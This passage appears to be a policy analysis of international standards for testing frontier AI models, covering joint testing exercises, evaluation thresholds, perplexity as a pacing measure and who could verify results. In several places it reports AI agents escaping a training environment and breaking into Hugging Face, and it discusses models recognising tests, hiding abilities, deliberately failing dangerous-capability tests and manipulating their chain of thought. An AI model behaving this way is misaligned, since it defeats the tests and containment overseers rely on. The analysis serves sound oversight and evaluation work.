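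The guide sets no thresholds, because NAAIMES left the interpretation of results out of its scope. This is a large gap. To fill it, states would have to specify the tasks, the effort and the number of attempts along with any threshold, because a figure such as 20% means very little without them. They would also have to decide whether a duty applies when results are inconclusive. If a model succeeds once in 20 attempts, the best estimate of its success rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. A duty that applies only when a tester has shown that the rate is above 20% would not cover this model, and developers would benefit from small tests. A duty that applies until someone shows that the rate is below 20% would cover it, which gives its developer a reason to pay for a larger test.

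The network's members agree on much more about the report. According to UK AISI, they think others should in principle be able to repeat an evaluation, testers should describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation, and non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings. They did not agree on how flexible a report template should be. NAAIMES also treats preregistration as good practice, in which testers write down and approve their experiments and a draft report before they start working on the model. This would stop a tester from switching to one attempt per test after seeing that ten attempts put the model over the threshold.

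A complete public report on a grid test could help an attacker. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI Safety Institute, sets out reporting principles for all types of evaluators, including developers. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the post argues for as much transparency as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but accepts that testers should withhold sensitive details such as cyber datasets. Under this approach, grid testers could publish the scores, the budgets and the number of attempts, and show the tasks and successful transcripts only to people they trust.

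### What happened when institutes tested the same models

Members of the network have run three joint testing exercises, and Singapore and South Korea have since run another. The first three were mainly about how to test, so their results are better evidence about testing methods than about the models. Singapore and South Korea also wanted to find out whether agents handle sensitive data reliably.

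| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Tasks and languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | School mathematics and reading comprehension; a benchmark in 14 languages, run by the United States |
| February 2025 | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards against five types of harm, in ten languages |
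| July 2025 | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; United Kingdom, EU and Australia for cyber | Two unnamed agents for fraud and leaks; two unnamed open models for cyber | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; two sets of capture-the-flag tasks |
| June 2026 | Singapore, South Korea | Three unnamed models | Data leaks in 12 workplace, customer-service and personal tasks |

The 2024 pilot showed that results can differ widely even on easy material. On the school mathematics problems, Singapore's first result was 89.9% and the American result was 96.4%, although both used the same model and the same worked examples. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* attributes the gap to how the testers' software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After the institutes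 compared their code, Singapore's result rose to 96.2%.

The testers deliberately used different prompts for the reading comprehension test. The UK gave basic instructions and got 73.3. Singapore added four worked examples and got 77.5. The United States had the model reason step by step, spent extra time improving the instructions, and got 82.7. Only the American result would have met a threshold of 80.

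The second exercise tested safeguards. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes it as an attempt to build a shared way of testing across languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that on average 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but privacy safeguards were weaker in English than in other languages.

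The exercise also exposed a weakness in automated grading. The grading model disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Most often, the grader had accepted a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. Vij and colleagues used the human verdicts wherever the two differed. This is safer, but requiring it for every language and every new model would be expensive.

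The United States is not among the participants listed for the second and third exercises. The network published the results of the third in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). That exercise was the first to test agents. For the half on fraud and data leaks, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. These figures overstate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent also failed if it could not complete a harmless task. Grading was also harder, and depending on the language, one grading model disagreed with the human reviewers on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%.

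The cyber half is more relevant to the grid. The testers gave each model ten attempts at each task, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On the easier set of 79 tasks, one model solved 57% on some attempts but not others, and the other model 49%, so a single attempt would often have been misleading. Doubling the cap to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI's later tests of stronger models found large gains well above 5 million tokens, so a cap that seemed high enough in 2025 would have been far too low for the models of 2026.

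Testers' mistakes caused some of the failures. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of a faulty test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Mistakes like these make a model look weaker than it is, which is more dangerous in a test of cyberattacks than making it look stronger. The published report also has an error that a fixed template might have caught. Its detailed results show that one model got worse as the testers made its output more random, but its summary attributes this to the other model.

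The 2026 exercise came closest to a trial of a shared standard. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore and South Korea agreed on the scenarios, models, grading model and scoring criteria, then built their test software independently. Each country ran every scenario ten times with each model. On the six scenarios that Singapore had designed, one model did everything correctly and safely in 58.3% of runs on Singapore's software and 35.0% on South Korea's. With 60 runs per country, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. For each of the other two models, the two countries' results differed by less than four percentage points.

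Almost all of that gap was in capability. The model handled data safely in at least 98% of runs on both versions of the software, but it completed the task correctly much less often on South Korea's version. The versions differed in how the agent reached its tools and how it talked to a simulated user, and Baek and colleagues do not establish which difference was responsible. For the grid, this suggests that two governments could agree on everything in a written standard and still get different results when they test what a model can do. They would do better to share the test software too, or at least to run each other's before comparing results.

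### Which tests are ready for a standard

The grid example has so far been about capability, meaning whether a model can carry out the attack when someone is trying to make it succeed. Behaviour tests, also called propensity tests, measure what a model tends to do without such pressure. A tester might give an agent routine maintenance work on a simulated grid and see whether it goes beyond its permissions. Safeguard tests check whether refusals and filters still work when people try to get round them.

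The three are easy to confuse in a single score. If a model fails to attack the simulated grid, it may lack the skill or it may be refusing. A refusal protects the grid only as long as the safeguard holds, and a lack of skill may disappear with the next version. In an example from Seah and colleagues, Canada's institute examined the results in Farsi and found that hidden malicious instructions were less likely to succeed than in English when the user's own request was harmless. The reviewers thought the models were less able to carry out the instructions in Farsi, and expected the models to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

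Competence can also hide bad behaviour. In one scenario in the Singapore and South Korea exercise, an agent had to write up security flaws without revealing secrets. All three models met at least 97% of the criteria for doing the job, but only 10% of runs met every safety criterion. Baek and colleagues also counted how often an agent never reached the risky step, because an agent that gives up early leaks nothing and looks safe. In one set of results, 19% of the safety checks for one model were ruled out for this reason.

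Capability tests with fixed tasks and automatic scoring are the most ready for a standard, and NAAIMES covers little else. Its guide leaves out tests of behaviour, safeguards and human uplift, and refers readers to other sources for problems specific to testing agents. The guide would cover a test of whether a model knows how a power grid works, but not a test of whether an agent could attack one.

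Behaviour is the hardest of the three to standardise, because small changes to a scenario can change what a model does, and some models detect that they are being tested. The results of safeguard tests depend on how inventive the attackers are, and someone may find a new way around a safeguard the day after it is tested. Agreeing on a pass mark for either would be premature. States could still agree on what testers must report, such as how many hours experts spent trying to break a safeguard, in which languages, and with what access to the model.

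### What standards bodies have written

Much of the technical groundwork comes from the United States. On 30 January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests models by voluntary agreement with developers, published the draft AI 800-2 and took comments on it until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Adoption is voluntary, but NAAIMES based its own guide on the draft and refers testers to it throughout.

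A companion document, AI 800-3, deals with the margin of error. NIST tested a statistical method on results from 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The method also estimates how difficult each question is, which would help testers distinguish a model that solves a few tasks every time from one that solves many tasks occasionally. In August 2026, NIST (2026) announced a broader framework, TEVV-Athlon, for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems, including agents. It is meant to be customisable for many kinds of AI, which helps a company assess its own product but makes results harder to compare between countries.

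The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to NAAIMES. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. External validity, which means that a test's results hold in real conditions, would be the hardest requirement for the grid test to meet, because nobody can check a simulated attack against a real one.

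The United States told the Security Council that it would not accept new global governance structures, but it has been helping to write the technical rules. NIST (2026) said in February that the network's early consensus reflected much of CAISI's work, and that CAISI would keep advocating for US interests in the network. American officials evidently find voluntary guidance among testing bodies easier to accept than a new international institution. According to UK AISI, members decided around their July 2026 meeting in Seoul that the network's next guidance would give particular attention to agents. A government that wanted to run the grid test would need that guidance more than any of the documents published so far.

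## The case for one standard and the ways it could fail

Two institutes can follow the same instructions and still get different results, as Singapore and South Korea found in June 2026. A shared evaluation standard would therefore take a lot of work to write, and more to maintain. Its supporters make four claims for it, some stronger than others: it would help states agree on when a duty applies, stop developers from competing by testing less, let states without testing capacity use other states' results, and spare developers from repeating tests.

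### Agreeing on when a duty applies

Developers now mostly decide for themselves which test results are dangerous. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, some publish safety frameworks that name in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use a biological or chemical weapon. But if each company chooses its own tests and thresholds, two companies could build equally dangerous models and only one conclude that it had to add safeguards.

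A government that attached a legal duty to such results would treat the two companies unequally. With a common standard, states could agree, for example, that a developer must notify them once its model completes a simulated attack on a power grid in more than 20% of tests. They might still argue about the threshold, since a state with a fragile grid would presumably want a lower one than a state whose companies build the models. But diplomats can bargain over how much risk is acceptable, and this is much harder when each side uses its own measurements.

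The worst outcome would be for every state to accept a wrong figure, which could happen if models behave differently when they recognise a test. Tests often contain clues, such as invented company names or unusually tidy files. In 2025, researchers found that leading models could tell test transcripts from records of real use far better than chance, though less reliably than people. By 2026, evaluators were reporting such recognition more often, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects it to increase further.

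A model that recognises a test might behave unusually well or hide what it can do. It might also cheat, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July.

Testers can respond by building scenarios from records of real use. They can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, for signs that it suspects a test. But in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) reports that OpenAI is gradually becoming less able to rely on the chain of thought. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing that reasoning down.

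Separate national tests would have the same problem, so it is a weak argument against a common standard. But a single format used around the world could make the problem somewhat worse, because descriptions of the format would spread through the text that models learn from. A good standard would therefore specify what testers report and let them vary the scenarios. It could also require them to report how often the model mentioned being tested, so governments would know when to give a reassuring result less weight.

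### Removing the reward for testing less

A developer that spends two months testing a model may lose customers to one that spends two weeks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

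If every developer had to run the same tests, none would gain by skipping them. But this holds only for the developers that the rule covers. A rule that bound only American companies would give Chinese companies an advantage. Companies can be careful without a common rule, as Bengio told the Security Council and Altman largely conceded, but a common rule would reduce the competitive disadvantage for those that are.

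Developers would then compete over their scores instead of the amount of testing. Companies want high scores on ordinary benchmarks, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes their models look more capable than they are. But a high score on a test for dangerous abilities brings duties, so a company has a reason to want a low one. It could train its model to fail or refuse the test's tasks while leaving most of the underlying ability intact. This would be harder to spot than an inflated score because people expect some failures.

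A fixed test also becomes outdated, even if nobody tries to game it. When MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, came out in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and random guessing would have scored 25%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%. If states had created a duty in 2020 for models scoring at least 80%, it would have applied to no model at first and to almost every serious one a few years later.

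Testers can keep a standard current by replacing the tasks regularly and keeping some of them secret. They would run the old and new tasks on the same models to link the scores. It would also help to follow Epoch AI, which counters selective reporting by adding results from its internal tests and from independently run leaderboards, whatever the outcome. But writing new tasks gets harder as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A standard that states could revise only at an annual meeting would probably fall behind.

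### Relying on tests that others have run

Most UN member states have no institute that could test a frontier model. Under a common standard, they could use results from states that have one. Many smaller countries already approve medicines largely on the basis of larger regulators' assessments, without repeating the trials. Shared results would help these states because an AI agent built in California can enter a government network in any country.

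Some test material is too dangerous to share. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a human uplift study in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack. To run it, the testers need a written list of those steps, which could also help a real attacker.

Commercial secrecy may be an even bigger obstacle. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the company had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A government that read only the public version could not tell whether it would have agreed with METR's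 interpretation.

METR published its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A standard could require a similar table with every result. A health ministry in a small country needs to know how much evidence the testers saw and how much they had to leave out, but it does not need the recipe for a simulated attack. The ministry would still need a way to check that the testers were honest.

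Some results would also have limited use abroad. In the testing institutes' second joint exercise, safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English. Kenya's government could accept another state's result on whether a model can break into a network, but it would be wise to run its own, cheaper check of how well the safeguards work in Swahili.

### Avoiding duplicate tests

If a developer wants to sell a model in five countries, each country could ask for its own tests. In the grid example, five separate sets of 300 long trials would use 45 billion tokens. Tests with human volunteers are slower and harder to repeat. A single result accepted by all five countries would save money and the time of the few people who know how to run such tests.

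Some duplication is worthwhile, however. In the 2024 pilot, the score Singapore measured on a mathematics test rose by more than six percentage points after the institutes compared their code. If Singapore had been the only tester, everyone would have used the lower figure. Two independent runs of each important test would catch many mistakes of this kind, and a third or fourth would probably add much less.

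A single standard could give every country the same false confidence if its test leaves out an important risk. Officials would be tempted to treat a pass as proof that the model is safe, and repeating the test would not reveal the omission. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in, for example, would have passed a test that covered only manipulation. Pachocki notes in *An Alien Mind* that they did not try to manipulate people into helping them, but that they crossed other boundaries, against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

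A government could reduce this risk by never certifying a model as safe. Its certificate would instead say that a particular version failed certain tasks on a certain date, at a stated level of effort, and it would expire when the developer changed the model. This would help officials who read the certificate closely, but many people would hear only that the model had passed, and an internationally agreed test would make that sound more authoritative than a company's own claim. The risk will probably remain however carefully states write the standard.

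### The proposal to use perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a much simpler standard than any the testing institutes have drafted. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He proposed common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

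On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They suggested perplexity as the shared measure. According to Constantin, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to those that did not.

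To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text that it has not seen. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The tester records the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and does this for all *n* tokens in the text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

To calculate perplexity, the tester divides 1 by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in a text. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16. The geometric mean is the square root of their product, 1/64, which is 1/8, so the perplexity is 8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1.

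Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call log-perplexity or loss. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to a loss of about 2.08. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several losses OpenAI disclosed. The other two columns below show these losses converted, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
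|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | about 50% |

Perplexity avoids some of the problems of ordinary tests. Testers can calculate it on any fresh text, so they do not run out of tasks. A raw model that only predicts the next word also has less opportunity to behave better because it is being tested. Pachocki's main argument is that surprising new abilities come mostly from better prediction, so testers could use perplexity to detect early signs of them before anyone knows what to test for.

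OpenAI's figures are also a reason to think the warning is needed now. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, which would leave governments little time to agree. The trend is less certain than these figures imply because, as OpenAI concedes, its test text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the method of measurement may account for the shape of the curve, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts it.

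### What perplexity misses

Companies divide text into tokens differently. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives the example of GPT-3, which uses about 50,000 tokens, and GPT-4, which uses about 100,000. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/64. One model treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity is 64. The other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/8, so its perplexity is 8. Their predictions are equally good, but the second model looks far better because its perplexity is lower.

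Differences in tokenization would matter for a shared limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would seem closer to any fixed limit than they are. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment is easy, and they are right about the arithmetic, since both models in the example have a perplexity of 2 when measured per letter.

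Choosing the text to test models on is harder. OpenAI measured its models on code from its own codebase, which rivals do not have and OpenAI is unlikely to share. A public text would soon end up in training data, so someone would have to keep a text secret and test every company's models on it.

A developer could also make its perplexity worse on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that an extremely capable model could do without the letter Z. If 1% of the tokens in the test text contained a Z, and a developer trained its model to give each of them a probability of about 1 in 22,000, the model's loss would rise by about 0.09. That is more than half the gap in loss between GPT-4 and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, but the developer's model could still do almost everything it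 could before.

Perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Its most important omission is the reinforcement learning that follows, which rewards the model for solving problems, writing code and behaving as an assistant should. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this his main objection on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

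Faisal's best evidence in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) concerns OpenAI's models. It compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index combines many benchmarks into a single scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*).

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
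| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index. Developers can optimise for the benchmarks in such an index, so the exact gaps call for some caution. But Kaplan's argument depends only on the ranking, and few people who have used both models would consider GPT-4o as capable as o3.

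Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion from OpenAI's graph, which shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came almost entirely from training after pretraining, and a limit on perplexity alone would have missed it.

Kaplan also fears that if a rule restricted only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly designed limit could therefore make incidents like those of summer 2026 more likely.

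### A standard with more than one measure

Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than this exchange might suggest. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity leaves out advances after pretraining, and he never asked for a limit based on it alone. Kaplan wants companies to keep sharing their losses, but he would add a score for the finished model's general ability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

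According to Faisal, he concluded that loss shows the least a model is likely to be able to do, but not the most, so a model with a high loss may still be capable. States could therefore apply a duty when a model's loss falls below one figure or its score on capability tests rises above another. With limits of 0.89 and 140, this rule would have covered GPT-4.5 because of its loss, and o1 and o3 because of their scores. A developer that worsened its model's loss on purpose would still have to keep the model's test score within the limit to avoid the duty, and one that moved its effort into reinforcement learning would raise its model's scores.

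An electricity company could not learn from either figure whether a model could attack its grid. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Governments could use general measures like these to decide when to look closely at a model, but they would still need tests for particular harms to decide what to do about it.

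Some researchers would prefer to limit the computing power that companies use. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this was convenient for regulators when progress came mainly from larger training runs, because they could track scarce resources such as chips and energy. Regulators can now learn much less from the size of a single run. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold above which California's law on frontier AI applies.

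Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest limiting the total computing power a company spends on making AI more capable, including on experiments. They want a definition that would still work if companies relabelled their activities to avoid it, and that experts could apply without much disagreement. A perplexity limit meets the second requirement better than the first. Larsen and colleagues also conclude that such a limit would be good but other ways of slowing development would be better, and they would accept it as part of a larger set of rules.

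Of the measures Kaplan wants to add, the speed of AI-assisted research will be the hardest for other countries to use. An outside tester can run capability tests on a finished model, but only the developer has the records that show how much work its AI systems are doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes some figures of this kind, and the company plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data. METR's October assessment covered the same subject, but most of its best evidence was never made public.

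## Who would run the tests, check the results and share incident reports

METR could examine Anthropic's research only because Anthropic gave it access, and Anthropic then decided how much of the evidence to make public. A shared evaluation standard alone would not change this. States could agree on the tasks, the number of attempts and the threshold, and still disagree about whom to trust with the model. They would also need ways to check the tester's result and to learn about failures that testing did not predict.

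### The possible testers

Developers run most tests today. They have the finished model, versions of it without safeguards, the training records and ample computing power, and they need nobody's permission. They also have the most to lose from a bad result, so they may not report it honestly. Their tests can also be unsafe, as when OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to contain agents during their own tests. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes leading companies as failing to police themselves or to design safe experiments. It adds that OpenAI wants independent auditors to check the labs' progress if the government will not regulate.

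Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deception, could do this work. They have only the rights a contract gives them, so the developer decides when they get the model, which version they test and what they may publish. METR is funded mainly by donations and does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. An evaluator that charged developers would have the same conflict of interest as a credit rating agency, because the company being evaluated would choose and pay it. A government could fix much of this by choosing the evaluator and funding the work through a levy on developers.

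The US government's tester, CAISI, cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or fine anyone. Joe Biden's administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and according to ABC News, supporters hailed it as a clearinghouse where labs would voluntarily submit their models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 that gave it access to their models before and after release. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it that year, a small fraction of the cost of training the systems it tests.

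Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute in June 2025 and gave it a more national mission, to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. China's government is unlikely to accept a certificate for an American model from a body with that mission, even though the DeepSeek results may well be right and anyone can download the model's weights and repeat the test.

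The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, is not a regulator and also relies on developers' consent. Its budget of roughly £66 million a year is several times what Congress gave CAISI's predecessor, and it has probably published more about how to test frontier models than any other government body. It gives away its testing software, Inspect, which lets outsiders rerun its methods on any model they can access. Developers could still stop sharing unreleased models if they disliked what the institute wrote about them.

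Only the European Commission's AI Office has legal power over frontier developers. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are insufficient, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model or appoint independent experts to test it, and can require access to the source code. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

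The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or refusing access. Developers have until August 2027 to make models already on sale before August 2025 comply. The AI Office also has to build up expertise, and in 2025 it put out a contract worth about €9 million for outside technical help, including with tests for loss of control. It must also protect trade secrets, so Kenya or Brazil might learn that the AI Office had restricted a model without learning exactly what its testers had found.

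No international body tests frontier models. A new one could do only what its members allowed, and the United States has already refused new global structures. It would appeal to smaller states because they would share in running it, but it would have to hire scarce experts and give staff from rival countries access to some of the most valuable files in the world. A lighter design would follow civil aviation, where the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, audits the national regulators that oversee airlines. An AI equivalent would check whether national institutes tested models competently, without needing access to the models itself.

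| Tester | Legal power over developers | Access to models | Funding | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None needed | Complete | Its own revenue and investors | Whatever it chooses, unless a law requires more |
| Private evaluator | None | What the contract allows | Donations or fees | What the contract allows |
| CAISI | None | By agreement; open models without asking | US Congress | Selected unclassified results |
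| UK AI Security Institute | None | By agreement; open models without asking | UK government | Methods, software and selected results |
| EU AI Office | Documents, tests, restrictions, fines | Can require it for models on the EU market | EU budget | Findings without trade secrets |
| New international body | Only what states grant | Only what states grant | Members' contributions | What members agree |

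The AI Office could do most of what a standard would need for American or Chinese models sold in Europe. If a developer kept a model out of Europe, testing would still depend on the developer's goodwill or its own government.

### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

Suppose the UK institute reports that a new model failed all 300 attempts at a simulated attack on a power grid, and Brazil wants to know whether to rely on that result. Verification means checking the result rather than taking the developer's or Britain's word for it.

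Brazil first needs to know that the model its citizens use is the one the institute tested. Training produces billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer stores as files. A computer can use these files to calculate a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single number. The developer could give the testers the hash during the test, and an inspector could later recalculate it from the files in a data centre. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights.

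The inspector could check a random sample of servers instead of all of them. If the developer ran an untested model on 1% of its servers, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This assumes that the developer cannot predict which servers the inspector will choose and cannot swap the files beforehand.

Two models with the same weights can behave differently, because the developer can change a model's instructions, tools, filters and how long it can reason before answering. A standard would have to list which changes require a new test. Testers would never finish if they had to repeat the tests after every change, but without any retesting a developer could attach powerful hacking tools to a model the day after it was approved.

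Outsiders can also compare a model's output with that of a trusted copy. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, computer scientists at Stanford, did this in 2024 for 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. The output of 11 services differed statistically from that of the weights Meta had published. A trusted copy is easy to get for an open model. For a closed one, the UK institute could keep a large sample of the tested version's answers and check the public version against it from time to time. This would reveal that something had changed, though not whether the change was dangerous.

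### Checking the testers' access

The 300 failures mean little if the testers could only send the model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary customer does. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that this "black-box" access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A tester with deeper access can study the model's internal calculations, train it further to bring out hidden skills, or read about how the developer built it.

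For the grid test, the UK institute would need at least a version of the model that does not refuse, enough tokens for long attempts, and the model's full chain of thought. It would also need enough time, and Brazil should know if the testers asked for 30 days and got eight.

The easiest remedy is to expand the kind of table that METR published with its Anthropic report to include what the testers requested and what they received. A developer has little reason to object, since the table need not contain secrets, and Brazil would also learn something from a refusal to publish it.

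This relies on the testers being honest about the access they had. Britain wants the leading developers to invest there, so Brazil might reasonably suspect the British institute of being too easily satisfied. A second institute from another country could test the same model, but the developer would have to trust a second group with it.

### Convincing a rival state without showing it the model

Friendly governments can solve much of this by letting each other's experts sit in on tests. But the United States will not give China unreleased model weights, and China will not show American testers all of its cyber tasks. They would need a way to run one country's test on the other's model without revealing the test or the weights.

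A sealed computer could in principle let a foreign tester evaluate a model without the tester seeing the model or the developer seeing the tasks. The developer loads the encrypted model, and the tester loads the encrypted tasks. The computer decrypts both in protected memory, runs the test, and releases only the agreed score and the hashes of the model, the tasks and the software. Some AI chips, including Nvidia's, already have protected memory and can produce a signed record of the software they have loaded.

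Arms controllers worked on a very similar problem from 1996 to 2002, when the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) designed equipment to check that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the warhead's design. The equipment hid its measurements behind a barrier and showed inspectors only a green or red light. It largely worked, but the governments never put it into use.

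Each side would have to trust the machine running the tests as well as the method. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any. China would be at least as suspicious of an American chip used to test American models. Arms-control experts proposed building several identical machines and letting the suspicious side choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. This is feasible for a simple radiation detector, but much harder for a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

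Even a machine that worked perfectly would confirm only that a particular model got a particular score on a particular set of tasks. If the testers had written poor prompts, or the model had deliberately failed, the result China received would be misleading even though the record of it was genuine.

### What remains unchecked inside the developer

All these checks begin with a model the developer has offered for testing. The developer may also have models still in training, models only its staff use, and experiments it never intends to release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an internal evaluation.

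European law is unclear about a model's escape during an internal test. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and a developer could argue that this exemption covers the escape. The Commission could reply that companies' other duties, such as assessing systemic risks and securing a model, cannot sensibly start only on the day of release. The Commission's argument is stronger for a new version of a model already on sale than for a purely experimental one.

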